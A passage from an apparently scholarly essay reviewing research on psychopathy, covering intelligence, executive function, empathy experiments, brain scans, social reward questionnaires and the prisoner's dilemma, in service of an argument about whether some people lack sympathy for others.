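In this example, a third of the psychopathic prisoners are clever, compared with a fifth of the other prisoners. A psychologist who worked only in the prison would wrongly conclude that psychopathy is linked to higher intelligence. She would also underestimate the intelligence of psychopathic men outside prison, most of whom are clever. If lower intelligence multiplied everyone's risk of prison by the same amount, she would no longer find the false link, but she would still underestimate the men outside.

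The distortion may be modest. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found no reliable difference between prison, clinical and community samples in the correlation between IQ and total psychopathy. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2013) excluded prisoners and found no consistent relationship in 48 samples. O'Boyle and colleagues rejected both the "evil genius" hypothesis and the opposite idea that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate. But samples of students and ordinary employees contain few people with extreme scores, so they can't replace a study of severe psychopathy outside prison.

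### Executive function

IQ tests measure executive function only roughly. Executive function is the abilities people use to hold back a habitual response, switch between tasks and keep track of changing information. Someone with a normal IQ might still be bad at stopping himself, and so could hurt people he cares about.

*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) pooled 50 studies with 5,694 participants and found that deficits in executive function were associated with antisocial and disinhibited traits, but not with interpersonal and affective ones. This helps the argument about values because it suggests that poor self-control belongs mostly to the impulsive side of psychopathy.

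In *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined each facet of psychopathy separately. They gave 811 American prisoners five tests of executive function. The men listed words beginning with a given letter, named colours while ignoring distracting words, did the same while switching between rules, built towers of discs in as few moves as possible, and explained proverbs. The researchers estimated IQ for 642 of the men, and the average was 98.9, close to that of the general population. But they had excluded men with an IQ below 65, a reading level below fifth grade or a psychotic disorder, so this average doesn't describe prisoners as a whole.

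Men with more interpersonal traits did better on every test except the tower. Men with more antisocial traits did worse on the two colour-naming tests and on proverbs. Men with more affective traits did slightly worse on all five tests, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The effects were small. The facets and age together explained 6.7 per cent of the variation in listing words and no more than 3.3 per cent on any other test.

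Verbal skill may explain the interpersonal result. Raters judge charm partly from an interview, and a man who finds words quickly may seem charming for that reason. The same skill would then raise both his interpersonal score and his intelligence score, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that manipulators have superior minds.

*Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* found that, among 214 offenders, men with more affective traits, such as a lack of guilt and sympathy, used less efficient strategies in a test of spatial working memory. Given this result, the London study and the small negative IQ correlation, "intact" is slightly too strong a description of such people's intelligence, and "nearly normal on average" is more accurate. None of these tests covers learning from punishment, where psychopathic people may have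 a more specific difficulty.

### Emotional intelligence

The gap is wider on tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions. *The relationship between trait psychopathy and emotional intelligence*, by Megías, Gómez-Leal and colleagues, included only tests that score people's answers to problems, not questionnaires on which people rate their own skill. Across 13 samples with 2,401 people, the correlation between psychopathy and test scores was −0.21. That correlation accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in scores, several times the figure for total psychopathy and IQ.

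Few of the participants were patients or offenders. When Megías and colleagues removed the four studies that used the PCL, the correlation strengthened to −0.28, so the relationship was weaker among people whom trained raters had assessed. Questionnaires agree poorly with ratings of coldness, so the larger correlation may apply more to people who describe themselves as callous than to people with severe psychopathy.

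An opponent of the argument could still use this result by claiming that psychopathic people can reason about shapes and words but not about feelings, and that they lack sympathy as a result. But the causation could just as well run the other way. A person who has never much cared whether his friends were upset has had little reason to learn how to calm them down. The test also includes questions about how well various responses would work in an emotional situation, and someone indifferent to the outcome may not think hard about them. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to look at the parts of the test separately and find out whether psychopathic people do better when they have a selfish reason to. Tests of theory of mind, in which people must say what another person believes, wants or feels, are more useful here than a total score.

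### "Successful" psychopaths

The clever person described in step 1 is rarely in prison, so the most relevant subjects should be psychopathic people who stay out of trouble. Researchers' definitions of success for this group include having no convictions, having a good job and offending less over time.

Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) recruited men through temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles. They compared 16 psychopathic men who had criminal convictions, 13 who had admitted crimes but never been convicted, and 26 men without high psychopathy scores. The unconvicted psychopaths did better than both other groups on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing. Their heart rates also rose more than those of the convicted psychopaths when they had to give a speech about their own faults. The unconvicted group had only 13 men, so these results need replication. If they hold up,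 they complicate the argument, because the more capable psychopaths also reacted more strongly to a socially uncomfortable situation and so may have had more of the social motivation that psychopaths are supposed to lack.

Babiak and colleagues (2010) used the PCL-R to assess 203 corporate professionals whose companies had picked them for management training. About 4 per cent scored 30 or higher, well above the rate expected in the general population. Companies rated people with higher scores as better communicators and strategic thinkers, but also as worse team players and worse managers, with poorer overall performance. The strategic thinking ratings aren't a test of intelligence, because charm can give someone a reputation for thinking strategically. The companies had also chosen these people for their promise, so the sample can't show how psychopathic employees do in general.

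Lasko and Chester (2021) analysed a much larger sample of 1,354 serious young offenders over seven years. Those who started with more psychopathic traits gained self-control faster, especially if they went on to reoffend less. Lasko and Chester interpret this as compensation, meaning that some psychopathic people learn to restrain impulses that would otherwise get them into trouble. Some of the difference in improvement may have arisen because offenders who began with less self-control had more room to improve. Greater restraint also doesn't imply greater sympathy, since a person might stop hitting people only to avoid being arrested.

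Intelligence might help in a similar way, but the evidence conflicts. Kim, Xu and Neumann (2024), in *Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence*, found the most violent offences among psychopathic men with an IQ below 85. They first checked that the PCL-R measured the same traits at low and average IQ, so the result is unlikely to come from scores meaning different things in the two groups. But the 2018 draft by Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cites one study in which more intelligent psychopaths committed more violence and another in which intelligence made no difference.

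Intelligence may change the kind of harm people do. Thomson and colleagues tested men and women in Bulgaria, about half of whom had been dependent on drugs. Among the men, antisocial traits were more strongly associated with aggression when intelligence was low. Callous, unemotional traits were more strongly associated with indirect aggression, such as spreading gossip, when intelligence was high. Police records would miss most indirect aggression, so a study that defined success as having no convictions would count a man who harmed people this way as a success.

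Researchers disagree about whether psychopathic people outside prison do well. *Dangerously Intelligent* (Silverio, Lyons and Burton, 2023) describes primary psychopathy as associated with career, educational and general success. Michels found no convincing evidence that people high in the dark triad get ahead, and thinks that writers who ask how they do so without superior intelligence are trying to explain something nobody has established. On the evidence here, Michels has the better case. Psychopathic people can hold good jobs, but that doesn't mean psychopathy helped them get those jobs.

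### First-person memoirs

Some people who call themselves sociopaths have written about their lives. Patric Gagne, who has a doctorate in psychology, describes in *Sociopath* (2024) a childhood with little guilt, shame or empathy, in which she stole things and stabbed a classmate with a pencil. Steps 1 and 2 need only real examples, and one accurate account like hers would provide an example of a person without much guilt who could finish a demanding degree.

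However, readers can't verify Gagne's self-report, and she was recalling feelings, or their absence, from decades earlier. An absence of guilt is also hard to report. Someone who has felt an emotion only weakly may believe she has never felt it, because she expects it to be as strong as other people say it is. Memoirs also can't show how common intelligence and persistence are among people with these traits, because writing a successful book takes both.

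They are more useful for suggesting what to test. Gagne writes that her apathy built up into a feeling of pressure, and that doing something wrong relieved it. She also describes a lasting attachment to the man she married. Neither fits someone who puts no weight on other people and hurts them for profit. In the model of the man deciding whether to cheat his neighbour, relief from pressure would increase the gain, s, and could lead a person to do harm without any reduction in w, the weight on others. Researchers could test this by measuring tension before and after a harmless forbidden act, and by checking whether people who report such relief also give less weight to others when they feel calm.

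## Noticing and sharing other people's distress

A man who walks past a crying child may not have noticed her, or he may have misread her face. He may have understood that she was unhappy and felt nothing, or felt a pang but kept walking because he was late. Only some of these explanations involve a missing motive. To find out which occur in psychopathy, researchers have studied each stage: noticing distress, working out what the other person feels, feeling something in response, and stopping or helping.

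### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair proposed a theory of how these stages connect. He borrowed the idea from research on animals. A dog that is losing a fight may bare its throat, and the winner then usually stops attacking. Blair suggested that people have a similar mechanism, which responds to a sad or frightened face or the sound of crying. He called it the violence inhibition mechanism. In an ordinary child, it would work roughly like this:

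1. A boy snatches a toy from a girl, and she starts to cry.
2. Her crying sets off the mechanism. His body becomes aroused, his attention shifts to her, and he tends to stop what he is doing. He doesn't have to work out what she is thinking first.
3. The feeling is unpleasant. After enough episodes like this, he associates it with snatching, much as Pavlov's dogs came to associate a sound with food.
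4. Eventually the thought of snatching a toy is enough to make him uneasy, so he holds back before anyone cries.
5. As he gets better at imagining what other people feel, picturing their distress has the same effect.

Blair thought this mechanism is weak in people who become psychopathic. A boy with a weak mechanism could learn that snatching is against the rules and that it makes other children cry, but the thought of snatching wouldn't make him uneasy. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* cites evidence that a sad face can stop a child's aggression.

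Blair's theory explains why people stop hurting others better than it explains why they help. A child who dislikes the sight of tears can feel better by leaving the room. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) cites research on young children who were easily upset by other people's distress but also good at managing their own emotions. Being upset made these children want to help, without overwhelming them. So even when Blair's mechanism works, it would not produce kindness on its own.

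Blair later replaced the special mechanism with a broader theory, the integrated emotion systems model. It gives the central role to the amygdala, which helps people learn which things and actions lead to good or bad outcomes. Bad outcomes include punishment and another person's fear or sadness, so a fault in the amygdala should weaken learning from both.

The change matters for the argument about values. On the first theory, psychopathic people lack something specifically social. On the second, they are poor at learning from bad outcomes in general, including other people's distress, so they could end up with very little sympathy even if the mind had no separate part for it.

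### Recognising fear and sadness

If Blair is right, psychopathic people should respond weakly to frightened and sad faces, and they may also have trouble recognising these expressions. In a typical test of recognition, people look at photographs of faces and choose the word that describes each expression.

Results conflict even among reviews that combine many studies. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* describes a meta-analysis by Marsh and Blair in which antisocial people were worse at recognising fear and sadness, especially fear. But psychopathic antisocial people did no worse than other antisocial people, contrary to what Blair's theory predicts. A second meta-analysis, by Wilson, Juodis and Porter, found that people with psychopathy were slightly worse at recognising fear, sadness and happiness. Deficits for fear, sadness and anger were larger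 when people had to answer in words.

*Psychopathy to Altruism* cites a third meta-analysis, of 26 studies, in which psychopathic adults and young people were worse at recognising all six basic emotions in faces and voices: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They had the most trouble with fear and sadness. Blair would expect that, but he wouldn't expect trouble with happiness, which isn't a sign of distress. A general weakness in recognising emotions could come from lack of effort or a poor vocabulary for feelings. It might also be greatest for fear because fearful faces are hard for everyone to recognise, and people often mistake them for surprised ones.

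Individual studies disagree too. In *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, 13 of 33 studies linked psychopathy, or some part of it, to lower accuracy. Most of the 13 used offenders or forensic patients. This is weaker support than it may seem, because such studies have many chances to find a link. A study that compares accuracy on six emotions with a total psychopathy score and four facet scores makes 30 comparisons. If there were no real relationship and the comparisons were independent, it would still have about a 53 per cent chance of at least one significant result in the expected direction. Real comparisons overlap and many studies make fewer of them, so the true chance is lower. On the other hand, small studies often miss a real effect.

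*An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions* tested incarcerated men with moving faces and found that psychopathy was unrelated to how accurately they recognised emotions or how intense they judged those emotions to be. Overall, the research suggests that psychopathic people are slightly worse at recognising emotions on average, but that many don't have this weakness. It can't explain much of their indifference as adults, because someone who usually recognises fear will usually know when his victim is afraid.

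A small weakness in recognising distress might matter more in early childhood, and tests of adults can't rule this out. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* suggests that such a weakness may hinder the development of concern for others. A toddler who misses some of the signs has fewer occasions to learn that hurting people is unpleasant, and by the time he can recognise them all, he may have stopped paying attention to them.

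### Working out what another person feels

Recognising an expression is only part of theory of mind. In 2003 Richell and colleagues gave psychopathic prisoners a harder test, in which people see only a pair of eyes and choose the word for what the person is thinking or feeling. The psychopathic men did as well as other prisoners, but they could take their time and choose from four words, which people can't do during an argument. In other research, however, people with higher psychopathy scores were less accurate at judging fear, happiness or sadness from another person's perspective.

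Drayton and colleagues (2018) tested whether 106 male offenders in a high-security prison took another person's perspective when nobody asked them to. Each man saw a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a cartoon figure facing all or only some of the dots. The researchers gave him a number and asked either whether he saw that many dots or whether the figure did.

When most people answer for themselves, they respond more slowly if the figure sees a different number of dots, so they seem to register the figure's view even though it is irrelevant. Men with higher PCL-R scores slowed down less. When the men had to answer for the figure, their own view interfered about equally regardless of their score. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic offenders can take another person's perspective on purpose but are less likely to do so automatically.

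However, the figure may interfere simply by drawing attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) developed a more sensitive measure and found that the effect was equally strong in social and non-social conditions. If attention explains the effect, Drayton's high scorers were less distracted by where the figure was facing, and the experiment is evidence about their attention. Habitually ignoring where other people are looking could still make someone less considerate, but that would differ from being unable to imagine what they think.

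Children may show the same gap between what they can do and what they usually do. According to *Thinking about Others' Minds*, boys with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits have the basic ability to work out mental states but seem less inclined to use it. They may keep hurting someone who is visibly distressed, especially if they stand to gain. A boy who does this for gain could be well aware of the distress.

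### Feeling something in response

Affective empathy means feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Researchers can study it by measuring changes in sweating or heart rate, which are harder to fake than questionnaire answers. In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to psychopathic and other prisoners. The psychopathic men sweated less than the others in response to pictures of people in distress, but not in response to threatening pictures. This is better evidence for a specifically social deficit than most of the work on faces. But sweating shows only that someone is aroused, and a person can be alarmed or disgusted by a picture without feeling concern for the person in it.

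In the moving-face experiment with incarcerated men, researchers found no relationship between psychopathy and either sweating or heart rate. That result is weak evidence against Blair, because emotional faces didn't arouse the men as a group any more than neutral ones did. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting a missing response in the more psychopathic men.

When researchers pooled eight studies that had used both clinical ratings and questionnaires, they found a correlation of −0.01 between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness, and 0.02 for Factor 1. These averages count against the idea that psychopathic people are emotionally unresponsive in general. But the tasks ranged from naming emotions to gambling, so the averages don't rule out a weak response to distress in particular.

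Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known experiment on whether psychopathic people can empathise when they try. They worked at a laboratory in Groningen in the Netherlands, and the Dutch authorities allowed offenders to leave their secure institutions for the scans. Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, a reprint of the publisher's press release, says that 18 people with psychopathy took part, along with a control group. The experiment had three parts:

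- The participants watched short films of one person's hand touching another's in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would watch a favourite film.
- They saw the films again, but this time the researchers told them to try to feel what one of the people in the film was feeling.
- While each participant lay in the scanner, a researcher touched his hand in similar ways. This showed which brain regions were active when he had the experience himself.

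The researchers could then see how active those regions were while he watched it happen to somebody else. During the first viewing, people with psychopathy had less activity than the control group in regions involved in movement, touch and emotion. During the second, the groups differed very little, according to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013).

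This doesn't prove that the two groups felt the same thing. An experiment with 18 people and a control group of similar size will usually miss a difference of half a standard deviation. Everyone also saw the films in the same order, so the second viewing differed from the first in familiarity as well as instructions. Brain regions that are active when a man is touched can also become active when he imagines being touched, whether or not he cares about the other person. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative because the only evidence is brain activity.

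Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, raise the related doubt that people told to empathise might understand the pain better without feeling any more emotion about it. To test emotion more directly, they scanned 67 people on probation or parole in Albuquerque, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The participants saw 54 unpleasant and 18 neutral pictures. Before each picture, the researchers told them to watch naturally, to increase whatever emotion it produced, or to decrease that emotion, without telling them how. After each picture, the participants rated the strength of their emotion from 1 to 4.

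When the high scorers simply watched, they had less activity than the others in most of the regions that Shane and Groat associated with emotion. When participants tried to increase their emotion, activity rose in all three groups. People's ratings of their own emotion broadly matched the scans, and the match may have been closest among the high scorers.

This is encouraging evidence that the high scorers could produce a feeling, but a rise in every group doesn't mean the groups ended up equal. Shane and Groat had predicted only that high scorers who were trying would match low scorers who weren't trying. The pictures also covered many unpleasant subjects, so participants could have made themselves more frightened or disgusted without becoming more sympathetic to anyone shown.

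Decety and colleagues' result conflicts with Meffert's. They scanned 121 male prisoners, including 37 with PCL-R scores of 30 or more. The prisoners saw pictures of hands and feet, some of them in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. Before each block, the researchers told them to imagine the situations shown happening either to themselves or to someone else.

High scorers had a typical brain response when they imagined themselves in pain, but an atypical one when they imagined someone else in pain. When imagining someone else, men with higher Factor 1 scores had less activity in the amygdala and in the insula, which is involved in bodily feelings. The average IQs of the three groups ranged from 97 to 103, so differences in intelligence are unlikely to explain this. The brain responses are what one would expect if psychopathic people knew what pain is like but didn't mind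 when others felt it.

Among the high scorers, Factor 1 scores also predicted activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. That region responds to many things besides enjoyment, so the scans alone can't establish that the callous men enjoyed the pictures or that they are cruel.

The two sets of instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Meffert's participants had to try to feel what another person felt, while Decety's had only to imagine that something was happening to another person. A callous man could follow the second instruction and remain unmoved. Decety's participants also saw each picture for only 1.4 seconds, which left little time for deliberate effort. If this is right, psychopathic people respond to others' pain when they try to, and merely thinking about the other person is not enough.

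### Ability and propensity

Keysers and Gazzola, in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, describe this as a difference between the ability to empathise and the propensity to do so. Ability is how well a person can empathise when he tries, and propensity is how readily he does it without being asked. They suggest that propensity may better predict whether someone will make sacrifices to help others. That seems likely, since in daily life nobody is there to tell him to empathise.

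In *A Motivational Framework for Psychopathy* (2020), Groat and Shane suggest that low propensity comes from a chronic lack of motivation to process emotional information. They think psychopathic people can process it, and do so readily when they have a reason or someone asks them to. Blair's theory, by contrast, implies that some of the mechanisms needed to process it are faulty.

These findings make "lacks empathy" too strong a description of psychopathic people as a group. Many of them can recognise distress and work out what someone else is feeling, and at least some can apparently have a fairly normal brain response to another person's pain. But they seem less likely to respond without prompting. A safer version of step 1 of the argument about values would be that their sympathy is weak or rarely active.

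That weaker claim might actually suit the argument better. If psychopathic people couldn't represent other people's suffering, their indifference might be a kind of ignorance, and an opponent could say that they lack a form of intelligence. If they can represent it whenever they want, the obvious explanation is that they don't want to. But there is another possibility, which is that they would care about other people's suffering if they noticed it more often. The attention test described earlier was meant to separate these cases. Here is what each explanation predicts for an experiment like Meffert's, with an opportunity to help added at the end:

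| Explanation | Response when simply watching | Response when told to empathise | Costly help after being told to empathise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to share the feeling | Weak | Weak | Little |
| Cares, but seldom pays attention | Weak | Normal | Normal |
| Able to share the feeling, but doesn't care | Weak | Normal | Little |

Meffert's results count against the first explanation but fit the other two equally well, because the experiment ended with the scans. The motivational account is also compatible with both. "Unmotivated" could mean that a man has no interest in what his victim feels, or that he avoids thinking about it because it would bother him or get in his way. Drayton and colleagues suggested that failing to take other people's perspectives may help psychopathic people avoid processing the emotional consequences of their actions. But a man who has to avoid thinking about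 suffering is not indifferent to it, so he would be a poor example of someone with no sympathy.

### How reliable the brain scans are

Most of the evidence that psychopathic people can empathise on request comes from brain scans, as does much of the evidence for Blair's later theory. Scans have a mixed record in this field. Jalava, Larsen and colleagues showed this for brain structure by counting null results. *Born this way?* lists three studies of amygdala size in people with psychopathic traits: one found a smaller amygdala, one found a larger one and one found no difference.

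Research on brain activity is also a problem for Blair's theory. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* combined many scanning studies and found more activity in the amygdala in psychopathy overall. Even a preliminary analysis of social and emotional tasks, such as looking at faces, found no sign of the reduced activity that most theories predict.

The difference from earlier work may be partly due to how researchers search the brain. Many earlier studies tested only regions chosen in advance, usually including the amygdala. This makes a small effect in those regions easier to detect, but it also means that a theory about the amygdala leads to many tests of the amygdala, and journals are more likely to publish the ones that succeed. Decety and colleagues chose most of their regions from earlier research, including their own study of 80 male prisoners, so their experiment was better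 suited to confirming the expected pattern than to finding a different one.

Blair's theory could still be right despite these results. The amygdala has several parts with different functions, and one part might be overactive while another is underactive. Its activity might also depend on the situation. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* suggests both explanations. They are plausible, but they could explain almost any result after the fact. To support the theory, researchers would have to predict before the scan which part of the amygdala will respond weakly, and to what.

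Different psychopathic traits may have opposite effects that hide some real differences. The Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince* describes a study by Ana Seara-Cardoso and colleagues of men from the general community with no psychiatric history. Their brain response to other people's pain was weaker in men with more callous traits and stronger in men with more impulsive ones. A total psychopathy score would average these effects and might show nothing. Similarly, *Born this way?* cites a study in which neither antisocial personality disorder nor psychopathic traits predicted amygdala activity until the researchers considered both at once. These results are a good reason to study callousness separately, but choosing which traits to separate or combine also gives researchers more ways to get a positive result by accident.

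Meffert's experiment and Shane and Groat's are a little less vulnerable to these problems because each compared the same people under different instructions. This cancels out many lasting differences between the groups, such as years of drug use. But samples of 15 or 18 people are still small.

### The comparison with autism

People often describe autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication, as the reverse of psychopathy. In 2005 Blair argued that autistic people have difficulty working out what others think, while psychopathic people have difficulty responding emotionally. If he was right, an autistic person may be slow to notice that a friend is upset but will care after noticing, whereas a psychopathic person will notice at once but not care.

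Jones and colleagues (2010) tested this contrast in *Feeling, caring, knowing* by comparing boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys, boys with conduct problems but no callous-unemotional traits, and ordinary boys. In one task, each boy imagined being aggressive towards someone and said how much he would care about the consequences, including the victim's feelings. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than ordinary or autistic boys did, especially when the aggression was a deliberate way to get something. Autistic boys mainly had trouble working out what other people were thinking. Boys with conduct problems alone showed neither pattern, so bad behaviour by itself doesn't seem to explain the lack of concern.

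This comes closer to a double dissociation than the comparison with Williams syndrome did, because each group did worse than the other at something. It suggests that being good at reading minds isn't enough to make someone care, and that a person can care without being especially good at it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the boys' answers. A boy who wants to seem tough may say that he doesn't care when he does. More seriously, the boys with psychopathic tendencies also said they would care less than ordinary boys about their own feelings, and they reported less fear. A generally weaker response to unpleasant feelings would produce the same answers. Blair's later theory would predict something like this, and the boys' lack of concern for victims would then be part of a wider problem.

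Brain scans also complicate the contrast between psychopathy and autism. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reviews a Finnish study in which Sun and colleagues scanned 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 ordinary men while they saw and heard other people's emotional expressions. In ordinary people, brain regions involved in movement and bodily sensation become active during such a task, as if the person were partly copying the expression. This activity was weaker in the psychopathic men for almost every expression, but in the autistic men only for laughter and disgust, so autistic men's response to distress may be normal.

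Crying was the one exception in the psychopathic group. Blair's original theory treats crying as one of the main signals that should stop an attack, so a weak response to it should have been among the easiest differences to find. Sun and colleagues did not measure the regions that Blair thinks are at fault, and the psychopathic men may have copied the sound of crying without being moved by it. But if copying can occur without concern, a normal copying response in Meffert's experiment doesn't show that the men felt concern either.

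## Enjoying company and giving weight to other people's interests

What people enjoy and choose is better evidence of their motives than a brain scan, which may suggest that someone shares another person's pain but can't show how much he would give up to end it. Psychologists have asked people with psychopathic traits which kinds of social contact they like, and have watched them divide money between themselves and others. Step 1 of the argument about values describes a person who lacks sympathy and doesn't care what anyone thinks of him. The research supports the lack of sympathy much better than the indifference to others' opinions.

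### Six kinds of social reward

Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, used a questionnaire that divides the pleasures of social life into six kinds. People rate statements such as "I enjoy treating others fairly" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The kinds are:

- admiration, which includes flattery, recognition and being liked
- prosocial interaction, meaning kind and fair relationships
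- sociability, such as going to parties
- sexual relationships, meaning frequent sexual experiences
- passivity, or letting other people make the decisions
- "negative social potency", which means being cruel to people, embarrassing them and using them

Foulkes and her team gave the questionnaire to 505 adults online and to 110 men in London, most of them students. *Social Reward Questionnaire—Adolescent Version and its association with callous–unemotional traits* (Foulkes, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 568 pupils aged 11 to 16, who took a version without the sexual questions. *Scenario-specific aberrations of social reward processing in dimensional schizotypy and psychopathy* (Aldridge-Waddon, Vanova and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 154 people, about three-quarters of them women.

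Participants in all four samples reported their own psychopathic traits. The table shows how each pleasure correlated with the affective facet, which covers guilt and sympathy, or, for the pupils, with callous-unemotional traits.

| Source of enjoyment | Online adults (505) | London men (110) | Mostly women (154) | Pupils (568) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty and power | +0.63 | +0.56 | +0.45 | +0.39 |
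| Kindness and fairness | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| Admiration | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Sociability | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Passivity | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| Sexual relationships | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.20 | not asked |

People who feel little guilt or sympathy enjoy kindness less and cruelty more than other people do, but they like parties about as much. They enjoy admiration a normal amount or slightly less. Charming, manipulative people may enjoy admiration a little more. Enjoyment of admiration correlated with the interpersonal facet, which covers charm and manipulation, at 0.10 and 0.21 in the two adult samples from 2014, but at only 0.03 in 2022. The 0.10 fell to 0.06 when the researchers controlled for age.

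So people can respond weakly to others' welfare and still enjoy praise about as much as most people do. This counts against the view that psychopaths have no social motives, and it is a reason to distinguish sympathy from what Byrnes calls approval reward. However, the questionnaire covers only the enjoyment of praise, and someone who loves praise might still not mind being despised.

The correlations with cruelty are probably too high, because the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. Someone who has just described himself as callous and manipulative is likely to agree that he enjoys using people.

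In the data from Foulkes and colleagues, even a very callous pupil would be expected to enjoy kindness at least as much as cruelty, though the gap would be much smaller than for his classmates. The correlations therefore don't show what the researchers call "inverted" social reward, in which being cruel is enjoyable and being kind is not. Pupils rated kindness 5.73 and cruelty 2.77 on average. Based on the correlations and the spread of ratings, a pupil two standard deviations above average in callous-unemotional traits should rate kindness at about 5.1 and cruelty at about 3.7. The six items measuring those traits were only weakly correlated with one another, which would weaken the correlations between the traits and the ratings. Correcting for this gives predicted ratings of 4.7 for kindness and 4.5 for cruelty.

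It is also unclear what people enjoy about cruelty. Foulkes and colleagues suggest it may be the victim's pain or the power that comes with causing it. In the model of the man deciding whether to cheat his neighbour, if he enjoys the pain itself, his weight on others, w, is below zero, so he counts a neighbour's loss as a gain. If he enjoys power, w could be zero, and he would be just as happy giving orders to people who didn't suffer from them.

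### Likes, coins and laughter

Questionnaires depend on honest answers, so Foulkes and colleagues also gave the London men a speed test. A cue showed whether a quick key press would certainly, possibly or never earn a point. In one game the points appeared with a pound sign, and in the other with Facebook's "Like" symbol. People who want a reward more should press faster.

Men with more interpersonal psychopathic traits were faster for Likes relative to pounds, with correlations of about 0.3, although the researchers had expected men with psychopathic traits to be slower for Likes. But interpersonal traits significantly predicted only the gap between the two speeds, not speed for Likes or for pounds separately. The affective facet made no difference. Both the Likes and the pounds were points that weren't worth anything.

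Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues tried something similar with cartoon figures that won coins or social rewards such as applause. None of the 30 correlations between psychopathic traits and performance was significant. In a follow-up where 42 people played for different kinds of social reward, 2 of 50 correlations were significant, about as many as chance would produce. How well people performed for a reward also had little to do with how much they said they enjoyed it, so these games may not measure enjoyment very well.

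Researchers have also studied the pleasure of company by testing whether laughter is contagious. O’Nions, Lima and colleagues (2017), in *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy*, scanned boys aged 11 to 16 while they listened to recordings of real laughter, posed laughter and crying. Sixty-two boys had disruptive behaviour, 32 of them with high callous-unemotional traits and 30 with low. Another 31 boys were typically developing. The three groups had similar IQs.

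Afterwards, the boys rated how much each sound made them want to join in or feel the emotion. On a seven-point scale, the typical boys gave real laughter 4.15 on average and the callous boys gave it 3.26. All three groups could tell real laughter from posed laughter about equally well, so the callous boys don't seem to have misunderstood what they heard. The callous boys had less activity in the anterior insula than the typical boys did, and this lower activity statistically accounted for about a quarter of the difference in ratings.

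The disruptive boys with low callous-unemotional traits gave an average rating of 3.54, which didn't differ reliably from that of either other group. The two disruptive groups also had similar brain responses in the regions where either differed from typical boys. The weaker response may therefore have more to do with disruptiveness than with callousness. It could also be a result of poor friendships as well as a cause, as O'Nions and colleagues note, because boys who are left out get less practice at laughing with others.

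Liking company also differs from wanting closeness. *Links Between Psychopathic Traits and Social Motivations* (2017), from Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, reports that people high in psychopathic traits tend to have shorter friendships and romances and to value long-term ones less. *A multi-method investigation of motive dispositions* (2024) tested 125 people outside clinics and found that those with more psychopathic traits reported a weaker motive for intimacy. Such people can still socialize often, since a person can enjoy a party without caring much who is there.

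### Power and relative position

In *Values, Goals, and Motivations Associated with Psychopathy*, Glenn, Efferson and colleagues (2017) asked 3,521 people online what they wanted from life. Those with more psychopathic traits placed more value on power, financial success and possessions, but not necessarily on personal achievement. They were more supportive of some social groups dominating others. They also cared more about their position relative to other people than about their absolute level of income or education.

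That last result is hard to reconcile with indifference to other people. Suppose a man can earn £50,000 where everybody else earns £25,000, or £60,000 where everybody else earns £120,000. He would take the £60,000 if he cared only about his own money, so if he prefers the £50,000, other people's incomes must matter to him. He might enjoy being ahead of them or wish them slightly ill. In the model, a weight on others of about −0.11 is enough to make him choose the lower salary.

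Dominance is a social motive under the definition in step 1, because wanting dominance means wanting other people to submit. Glenn's respondents therefore seem to have a different mix of social motives from other people, and some of theirs are stronger than usual. Byrnes's opponent, who thinks people learn to seek status, could also accept this finding, because a survey of adults can't show where their wish for power came from.

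### The prisoner's dilemma

Surveys show what people say they value. To find out how much people will sacrifice for others, researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get £2 if they cooperate and £1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player £1 more and costs the other £2. Someone who values the other's money at w times their own should therefore cooperate if 2w is greater than 1, that is, if w is above 0.5.

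This reasoning applies to a single game with a stranger. In repeated games, a partner can retaliate, so even a selfish player may earn more by cooperating. Over 20 rounds against a partner who starts by cooperating, always returns cooperation, and returns defection two times out of three, a player who always cooperates earns £40, while one who always defects earns about £35 on average. A completely selfish player who thinks ahead would cooperate until the last round. A player who keeps defecting may be impatient or slow to learn, and his w could have any value.

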